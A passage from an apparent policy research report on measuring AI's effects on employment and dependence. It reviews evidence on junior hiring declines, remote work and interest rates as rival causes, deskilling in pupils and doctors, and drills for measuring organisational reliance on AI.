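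The other assumption is that early outcomes still lead to the same long-run results as in the older data. AI is likely to break this assumption because it may change what a skill or a first job is worth. If firms stop paying for the knowledge the exam tests, the $100 is too high. If AI does the work second-year accountants used to do, having a job after one year may no longer lead to a career. No method can use records from 2010 to 2020 to determine what a first job will be worth in 2040.

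Early outcomes can fail to predict later ones even without a new technology. Job Corps raised earnings three and four years after the lottery. If those gains had lasted, the program's benefits would have exceeded its costs by more than $4,000 per participant. But records showed that the gains declined, and the costs exceeded the benefits by about $10,300 per participant. An index built from the early earnings would probably have predicted some lasting gain.

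Early data also predict individual lives poorly. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used surveys of American children from birth to age 9 to train thousands of models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15. Most of the outcomes were hard to predict, and the best models did little better than a very simple rule. A surrogate index could still work, because it only has to be right about the average difference between two groups. But when early measurements explain little of how people's lives turn out, an effect could more easily come through something nobody measured.

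For AI, a surrogate index is therefore better suited to warning of harm early than to showing that a system is harmless. An agency could publish its prediction after two years, compare it with the real outcomes as they arrive, and revise the index when the two diverge.

### Why AI is a harder case

People and firms choose whether to use AI, and difference-in-differences does not always remove the error this causes. A firm may buy AI when its profits are low, just as the trainees LaLonde studied joined their programme when their earnings were low. If the firm's profits would have recovered anyway, researchers using this method will wrongly attribute the recovery to AI. Besides checking earlier records, researchers can study changes that people did not choose, such as an employer giving a tool to one office before another.

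AI can also affect people who never use it. Suppose two illustrators each earn $30,000. One starts using an image generator, takes some of the other's clients and earns $36,000, while the other's income falls to $24,000. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of $12,000 from AI, because it counts the comparison illustrator's loss as part of the benefit, even though their combined income has not changed. Assigning the tool by lottery among illustrators would give the same misleading answer, because users and non-users would still compete for clients. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to compare whole towns or markets, some with the tool and some without, and include the non-users in each. That is difficult to do when studying illustrators, who may have clients anywhere in the world.

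Finally, it is getting harder to find people whom AI has not reached. A comparison group can still be useful when some of its members find a substitute. About 72 percent of the Job Corps control group took some other course, so the study measured the effect of Job Corps compared with whatever else was available. An AI experiment would similarly measure the effect of an official tool on people who may already have their own. Suppose that using AI lowers pupils' unaided essay marks by 10 points, and that 90 percent of pupils use AI in schools with an official AI tutor, compared with 60 percent in other schools. Average marks would then differ by 3 points. Dividing that difference by 0.3, the gap in the share of pupils using AI, gives the 10-point effect, much as the housing study adjusted for families who never used their vouchers. But this calculation requires an accurate measure of AI use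 in both groups. If 90 percent of pupils used AI in every school, average marks would not differ, and the experiment could not detect even a large harm.

### Staged rollouts in schools and public offices

Governments control when their own schools and offices adopt AI, and they seldom install a system everywhere on the same day. In a randomized staged rollout, they draw lots to decide the order. The places still waiting serve as a comparison group for those already using the system. Because every place eventually gets it, the lottery is easier to defend.

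Suppose a benefits agency has 120 offices and brings in an AI system in four groups of 30, six months apart. Before the start, auditors find that 5 percent of decisions are wrong in every group. A year later the figure is 7 percent in the first group and 5.5 percent in the last, which has not started using the system but is also subject to a new benefits law. The effect is (7 − 5) − (5.5 − 5), or 1.5 percentage points. The same design would work for waiting times, successful appeals, or how well staff decide cases without the system. To have a baseline, agencies must measure all of these before the first office starts.

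Comparing the wrong offices can hide a harm that grows over time. Suppose errors rise by 1 point in each year of use, as staff lose the habit of checking. In the year after the last group starts, its errors rise by 1 point, but so do those of the first group. A researcher who used the first group as the comparison would find no effect. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each group only with offices that have not started yet, but this is possible only until the last group starts, 18 months into the rollout. After that, the agency can compare offices with longer and shorter use. If the harm stops growing after three years, however, offices with five years of use and offices with three and a half will have the same error rates, even though both make more errors than before they started using the system.

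An agency could therefore keep a few offices off the system for longer. Job Corps kept its control group out for three years, and only 1.4 percent of that group enrolled in that time. Holding back a few offices is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the system helps, but much harder once staff believe it does.

When schools or offices adopt AI at different times, researchers can compare people who pass through them over a longer period than they can compare the staff who stay. If one school gets an AI tutor in 2027 and another in 2029, pupils who leave the second school in 2028 will never have used the tutor in class. Researchers could follow both schools' leavers through tax records into the 2040s, as they did with the children of Moving to Opportunity. For this, the education ministry would have to record each pupil's identifier, permission to link it to tax records, and the date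 their school started using the tutor. The study would measure the effect of the school's tutor, not of AI in general, because many of the pupils would be using chatbots at home.

AI systems also change faster than class sizes or housing vouchers. If the supplier updates the model between the first group's start and the last group's, the late offices get a different product, and researchers can't fully separate the effect of longer use from the effect of an older version. Recording the version behind each decision would at least show when the product changed. Offices can also affect one another. If managers send difficult cases from the AI offices to the ones still waiting, the waiting offices will make more mistakes and the AI will look better than it is. Assigning whole regions by lot would prevent most of this, but the results would be less precise because there would be fewer units to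 compare.

Choosing the order of offices by lottery matters as much as staging the rollout. Ministers may prefer to start with the most willing offices, but these are likely to have better managers or worse backlogs than the rest, which would bring back the problem LaLonde exposed. Even a well-run rollout can measure only what happens in the places that take part. A government cannot decide by lottery which private employers adopt AI, so researchers studying displacement across the whole economy have to choose their own comparison groups, as LaLonde's economists did.

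## Displacement: what payroll and tax records show so far

Economists studying displacement compare occupations, industries or firms that differ in their exposure to AI. Several have found that young people have fared worse since late 2022 in work with high potential exposure. They disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It used published task scores to sort occupations into five groups by potential exposure to AI, and tracked employment in each group by age.

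They found no mass displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest:

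0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent shortfall is too high if some young people who could not get exposed jobs took less exposed ones instead, because they would have added to the growth of the comparison group. Of every 1,000 workers in this age group in November 2022, about 570 had exposed jobs and 430 did not. Employment then fell by about 63 in the exposed jobs and rose by about 43 in the others. If all 43 had been diverted from exposed jobs, the less exposed jobs would not otherwise have grown, and the shortfall would be 11 percent.

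Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, though this contrast was weaker in more recent usage data. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and less exposed jobs. ADP's pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so cuts to these would not appear in the data.

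ADP's clients are not typical of the country. The fixed set includes few firms with under ten employees, and only firms that survived throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed group in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the survey, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed group fell 7 points behind in the ADP data and moved 25 points ahead in the survey. Some of this conflict comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Even so, the 19 percent figure applies to ADP's clients and may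 be well above the national figure.

### Official records of hiring and graduates

Government records cover far more employers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which do not record occupations, so it scores each industry in each state by its potential exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the decline came from reduced hiring.

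The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk. A firm that hires 20 people a year for a staff of 100 has about the same hiring rate as one that hires 18 for a staff of 88. Someone who looked only at the rate would wrongly conclude that the problem had passed.

Tucker found that hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to businesses' use of AI. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 4 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they were using AI. Either employers acted on what they expected AI to do, or something else reduced hiring at about the same time.

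In *Graduating Into Disruption* (September 2026), Orr, Tucker and Warren looked at graduates instead of jobs. They scored each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates used to enter, then compared graduates' outcomes using Census Bureau data that link university records to job histories. Graduates of the most exposed majors were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first, and their early earnings were 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

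Sorting people by degree avoids the problem of diverted workers, because someone who studied accounting and now works in a shop still counts as an accounting graduate. It probably also explains why pay fell in this study but not in ADP's data, which record what employers pay the people they hire into exposed jobs. The graduate data also include people who never got such a job.

### Why hiring matters more than layoffs

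Employers can shrink a young workforce without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25, all of whom joined at 22 and stayed. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the firm hires 25 replacements. If it hires 22 a year instead, after four years it will have 88 employees in that age group, a fall of 12%, about the same as in the ADP data.

The ADP records fit this account. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The gap between the two groups came from hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so layoffs may matter in some places.

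The news article *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger national estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and a group called RAISE US. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." Because the estimate compares the present with a trend line, it does not isolate the effect of AI, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes.

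Unemployment figures catch little of this. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café is employed, and one who stays at university is not looking for work. Figures based on benefit claims miss even more, because most people need a recent job to qualify. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use monthly claims to calculate the risk of unemployment in each occupation, and acknowledge that the claims may not include recent graduates.

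Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 has been above the rate for all workers since 2022, according to New York Fed data cited in the University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* (2026). It is less clear that AI is the reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) compared young graduates with young people without degrees, whose jobs have much lower potential exposure to AI. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years, and their employment rates also moved together.

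A general slowdown in hiring would produce this pattern. AI could also produce it if graduates who lose out on exposed jobs take work, such as café jobs, that would otherwise have gone to non-graduates, leaving those non-graduates unemployed. Overall figures for graduates and non-graduates cannot distinguish these explanations, but records that follow individual graduates could, because they would show where people with exposed degrees ended up.

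### The Danish puzzle

None of these American studies has data on which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's linked Danish data include this information. Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, but the gap was about as large before ChatGPT existed. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time, therefore gives an effect close to zero. Users who reported saving more than an hour a day had no earnings gain either. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

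AI users changed occupation more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but people often change occupation for better pay, and too few users switched to raise average earnings.

The puzzle concerns young workers. In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. Young workers' share of employment in the occupations studied was about 8 percent and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If AI use had caused this, the fall should have been steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference, and could rule out one larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the most their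 adoption could have contributed is:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is about a quarter of the fall. French results are similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. They also reported that total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The French finding is weaker evidence on this point because total employment can hold steady while a firm replaces junior staff with senior ones.

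The simplest explanation is that something other than AI reduced the hiring of young people, but the Danish comparison could also have missed an effect of AI. Employers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, which would reduce hiring at firms whether or not they had adopted it. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that provides some evidence against this. Employers who were shown evidence of AI's abilities came to believe that it could automate more office work, but did not change their hiring plans.

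Adopters could also take business from their competitors. If a marketing agency uses AI to win clients from a rival without it, the rival may be the one that stops hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects are small, because adopters would have to grow or shrink to cause them, and on average they did neither.

The comparison is also weaker because many workers used chatbots without any encouragement. About 7 percent did so daily at workplaces that took no initiative, compared with 18 to 28 percent at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, depending on what else the employer provided. If each daily user made 10 percent of their own working hours unnecessary, total hours at the encouraging workplaces would be only 1 to 2 percent lower than at the others, a difference the study could not reliably have detected. The study's data also end in December 2024, and the gap between the most and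 least exposed young workers in the ADP data has since grown from about 13 points to about 20.

American evidence on adopters is mixed. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) describes research that identified adopters by their job ads for staff to integrate AI, and found that junior employment fell at those firms, mainly through slower hiring. But compared with a firm that encourages its clerks to try a chatbot, a firm that creates specialist AI posts may be using AI more seriously, or it may be a technology company that was already cutting back.

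### Testing the rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how much of their results other differences between occupations could explain. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026, at firms with records since 2018. Each row after the first compares occupations that are similar in the characteristic listed.

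| Occupations compared are alike in | Gap in employment growth | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | ±8 |
| Share of job ads offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 points | ±11 |

Rising interest rates are a plausible alternative explanation for the Stanford group's findings, because the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet are among those who have questioned whether AI explains the findings, in *Looking for the Ladder*. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment claims, which are usually much rarer in exposed occupations than in others, began to catch up in those occupations in early 2022 and rose in step with interest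 rates. Once they accounted for rates, the release of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more.

That result is convincing for layoffs, but less so for hiring. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall. Tucker estimated that interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025, but not the sudden fall in hiring. The interest rate row in the table may miss how higher rates affected software and consulting firms, because its measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

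Remote work is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, which could make them prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI could do. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high potential exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that advertised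 more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire fewer juniors.

In the ADP data, the gap in young workers' employment growth between jobs more and less exposed to AI barely shrinks when the comparison is limited to occupations equally suited to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an AI effect. They attribute the conflict mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and job advertisements, not payrolls. The two groups also measured junior hiring differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by the worker's age. The clearest test comes from occupations that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in these jobs than in less exposed on-site jobs, so remote work cannot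 be the whole explanation, although it may account for much of the decline in office jobs that people can do from home.

Trends that began before ChatGPT could also mislead. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed, since office staff could keep working at home. They then lost about 30 points. The first 13 or so erased the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the other 17 took them below their position in 2018 and 2019. If the end of the pandemic boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

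Frank and colleagues analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a gap that opened before ChatGPT's release. Graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work sooner after ChatGPT's release, and those who entered exposed jobs started on higher pay. This appears to conflict with Orr and colleagues' finding that exposed majors did worse. One possible reason is that the LinkedIn analysis leaves out people who found no job within three years, while the official records can count them. The LinkedIn salaries are also estimates from a commercial model, so the official earnings data probably deserve more weight.

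Of the factors in the table, education matters most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, to a size that could just about be chance. In the version that uses firms with records only since 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6. One possible reason is that pandemic school closures left recent graduates less prepared. Another, suggested by Tucker, is that workers in exposed occupations have been spending longer in education. In that case, a young person who takes a master's degree and starts work at 25 would be missing from the employment figures for 22 to 24-year-olds without being worse off.

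Education could equally be the route by which AI does harm, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the 18 and 9 point estimates as the ends of a range. They also found that, among occupations few graduates enter, workers up to age 30 fared worse in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, which problems specific to graduates cannot explain.

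### What employers and workers report

The Census Bureau asks firms that use AI whether it has changed their number of employees, in an occasional supplement to its biweekly business survey. Few reported a reduction in the first supplement, in the winter of 2023 to 2024. But a firm that stayed at 40 staff but would have grown to 45 without AI would probably answer that nothing had changed. So would a firm that replaced two junior writers with two software engineers. The question covers only the size of the workforce, but the studies above suggest that the change is in who gets hired.

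Since 2025, New York State's mass layoff notice form has included a checkbox for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the cuts. For months after the state added it, no employer ticked it. The notices cover only layoffs, generally of 25 people or more, at private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state, so they would miss a hiring freeze of any size. Employers may also have left the box blank to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with their workers, or because they did not know which cuts were due to AI.

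Public announcements give a very different picture. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Encoura's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 23 percent of the nearly 444,000 cuts announced in the first half of 2026, or about 102,000. AI was the most common reason for four months in a row, and employers had already attributed more cuts to it by midyear than in all of 2025.

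These announcements may exaggerate AI's role. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they made because of weak results or too much hiring during the pandemic. Investors may welcome automation, while admitting to overhiring makes managers look careless. An employer can therefore have reason to mention AI in a press release and leave it off a government form. Announced cuts are also a small part of the labour market, since American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

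*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, conducted in the summer of 2026 for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had received an AI-related promotion or advancement. Three percent of the roughly 160 million Americans in work would be nearly 5 million people, whereas employers attributed at most about 200,000 job cuts to AI in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

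Some of the difference must come from small or unannounced layoffs. But surveys are unreliable for rare events. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, those errors would account for a third of the result. Laid-off workers also seldom know the reason, and people who never got a first job can't report losing one. Such questions can show what people believe about AI, but neither employers' nor workers' answers can replace a count of whom firms hire.

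### The data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to a different prediction, which the right linked data could check.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employers use AI for junior work | Junior hiring falls after a firm adopts AI, mostly in the jobs whose tasks it takes over | The date and purpose of each firm's AI use, joined to payroll records with age and occupation |
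| Employers expect AI to do the work | Junior hiring falls before adoption, at firms that plan to use AI | Firms' expectations and vacancies, joined to their later hiring |
| Remote work | Junior hiring falls where teams work from home, with or without AI, and recovers if they return | Days on site for each job, by firm |
| Interest rates | Junior hiring falls most at firms that depend on borrowing, and recovers as rates fall | Firms' debts, and job records that cover earlier rises in rates |
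| Longer education | Young people enter the same jobs a year or two later | University records joined to job histories beyond age 25 |

ADP removes firms' identities before researchers see the data, so nobody can add information about which firms use AI. The Census Bureau could add that information to state wage records by linking them to its compulsory Annual Business Survey. In Washington State, whose wage records include occupations, it could also see which jobs firms had stopped filling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally have frequent data on every worker in the country, including age and occupation. Those data would settle whether the ADP figures hold nationally, but without a record of AI use they would not resolve the dispute over the cause.

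Denmark is closest to having the whole set, but Humlum and Vestergaard argue that surveys are also needed because its registers don't show how work changes inside firms. Repeating their survey in 2027 would show whether the result still holds now that AI can do longer tasks. The new survey should also include questions about remote work and hiring plans, since employers cannot reliably recall in 2030 why they left a post empty in 2027.

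No official American series records where each firm's employees work, so remote work would be the hardest gap to fill. It would help to add one question to the Annual Business Survey asking what share of staff work from home on a typical day. The question would need to run in the same years as the AI questions, or researchers would again have to infer one from the other.

People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 will be 27 to 30 by the end of 2031. If employers are only delaying their first jobs, their employment in exposed occupations should recover as they get older. If they have missed the training those jobs provide, the shortfall will persist as they age, and firms will start to run short of experienced staff. Linked records can show which is happening if agencies follow the same people and group them by their degree or the job they first sought, rather than their current job.

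## Dependence: measuring reliance and lost skills

Dependence on AI takes three forms, and each needs its own measurement. Some people rely on a chatbot for company or comfort and feel distressed when they cannot reach it. Others hand work to AI and lose the skill of doing it themselves, or never acquire it. Payroll records can show that a firm stopped hiring juniors, but not whether the people it kept could still do the work without AI. Organisations can also become unable to operate without a supplier's system, even if no one there feels attached to it.

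Hours of use measure none of these. A programmer may spend six hours a day using AI on code she could write alone, while a pupil can copy a week's homework from a chatbot in ten minutes. A hospital pharmacy may need its AI for only two seconds per prescription, yet have to close without it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on video games, where deeply involved players can be better off than lonely people who play less.

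### Emotional reliance

Researchers usually measure emotional reliance with questionnaires. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being separated from the chatbot) and compulsive use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the published scales behind the questions, so an agency could use the same ones.

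On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users who had started with similar scores.

Neither result shows what chatbots cause. Everyone in the trial used one, so the average changes could reflect the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also chose how long to talk, from 1 to 28 minutes a day with an average of 5.3, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) raises the same objection about the missing control group. It also describes a smaller trial in which 89 people used a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day, while a comparison group of 60 carried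 on using the internet and AI as usual. That comparison is fairer, but the groups are small and some of the 60 probably used chatbots too.

The questionnaires also have weaknesses. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of chatbot use, and about half the participants had already been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so the trial had no true baseline. These first scores averaged 1.45 out of 5, close to the bottom of the scale. If 5 percent of people moved from 1 to 4 and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.15, so an agency should publish the share of people above a fixed score as well as the average.

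The four measures can also move in opposite directions. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot, and a single "reliance" score would have hidden both changes. Loneliness is the most useful measure for a long-running panel survey because interviewers can also ask people who have never used a chatbot about it. By asking the same people every year, researchers can see whether loneliness came before or after heavy use.

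### Skill without the AI

The only direct way to find out whether people have lost a skill is to test them without AI, as their work with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores during the AI period overestimated how well they would later do alone.

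*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group could consult an AI that already had the answers, but lost access without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of those three, compared with 74 percent for the control group. The AI group also skipped more problems, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

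That gap is too large, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, since weak participants could get their answers from the AI. In the second experiment Liu and colleagues chose whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points, 71 percent against 77. The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance. They also asked people how they had used the AI:

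| Group in the second experiment | People | Solved without AI | Change since first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | +11 points |

These results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. People who left the AI alone (last row) beat the control group, which had no AI, so they were probably more determined to begin with, which the first test did not detect. The people who asked for answers may have been less determined. The 6-point gap between the full groups doesn't have this problem, because people were assigned to those groups by lottery.

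The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. Pay did not depend on the answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar experiments, including one that found no loss of skill after AI help, and concludes that they do not establish lasting harm.

### Thirty months of Chinese exam results

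The strongest longer-term evidence on students comes from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months. The local education bureau asked the pupils in a June 2025 survey when they had started using generative AI, and supplied their homework and exam results. The paper used difference-in-differences to compare pupils who started using AI with the roughly 20 percent who never did.

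Before one group started using AI, the two groups' marks were almost identical. Within six months, the AI users' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. A school that tracked only homework would have thought its pupils were improving.

Scores on the high school and university entrance exams fell more slowly. The average loss among all AI users was about 7 percent in June 2025. Among pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier, it was 24 percent for the high school exam and 18 percent for the university exam. A slower decline makes sense because these exams cover several years of work, some of it from before the pupils had AI. But few pupils had started by June 2023, so the two-year figures come from a small and possibly unusual group. Most pupils also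 took each entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not check earlier trends as they did for the monthly exams.

Pupils had to remember when they started using AI. If the dates they gave were too late, their marks would have begun to fall before those dates, and the data show no such fall. A pupil might also turn to AI because he has stopped trying, and the study would then attribute to AI a decline that would have happened anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of 20 percent in six months are extremely rare without AI. Only five pupils who were not using it had one. This is good evidence against ordinary setbacks as the explanation, though the study covers only one county.

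There is more dispute about whether the harm comes from AI itself or from how pupils use it. About 81 percent of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high marks, that AI had probably done it for them. Those who spent as long on it as non-users had small losses. Cognitive Resonance's *The 50 Percent Problem*, a commentary strongly opposed to AI in schools, reports data from Strömberg on how long AI users worked. More than five months after starting, only four AI users ever spent more than 65 minutes on homework, about the average for non-users. Pupils could perhaps use AI without harm, but few chose to work that way. A well-designed AI tutor may do better. Strömberg and colleagues cite a trial in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a specialised AI tutor than in class.

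The loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25 percent for pupils in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, possibly because pupils and teachers were adapting. The harm grows the longer a pupil uses AI, but may be smaller for pupils who start later. A study that ended in 2025 cannot show which effect will be larger in the long run.

American evidence is similar. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from students learning mathematics, which gave them a baseline from well before ChatGPT. They found that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. They note that self-report surveys had shown little change.

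### Doctors with and without AI

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because hospitals already count how often each doctor finds growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight suspicious tissue on the screen. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without the software. The share of these in which they found at least one adenoma, a common type of such growth, fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

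The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It had no comparison group, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the shares were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' shares before and after AI were not reliably different.

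The trial contradicts the Polish study less clearly than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a loss slightly smaller than the Polish one could have gone unnoticed. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the roughly two years the trial took them, which could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of training, found that doctors who had learned with AI later performed better, but it included only six doctors.

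The Norwegian researchers used their country's existing register of colonoscopies. A register that also recorded whether AI was running could show each year how well doctors perform without it, provided they still do some procedures without AI and not only the easy ones.

### Switching the system off

An organisation can depend on AI even if every employee keeps their skills, because it may no longer employ enough people to do the work without it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that AI can turn from a helpful tool into a practical necessity once it raises expectations about the speed and volume of work. Surveys detect this poorly, because managers who have never worked without the system can only guess how they would cope if they lost it.

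An organisation can measure its reliance on an AI system, rather than guess at it, by running a drill. It switches the system off for a set period, continues its normal work, and records how much it completes and how many mistakes it makes. Suppose a benefits office had 100 caseworkers before it adopted AI, and each decided 7 claims a day, or 700 in total. It now has 80 caseworkers, and in a drill they decide 6 claims each a day, or 480. Of the 220-claim shortfall, 140 comes from having 20 fewer people and 80 from the remaining staff working more slowly. Retraining could recover the 80, but the office would have to hire people to recover the 140. It can only make this calculation if it recorded its output before it adopted AI.

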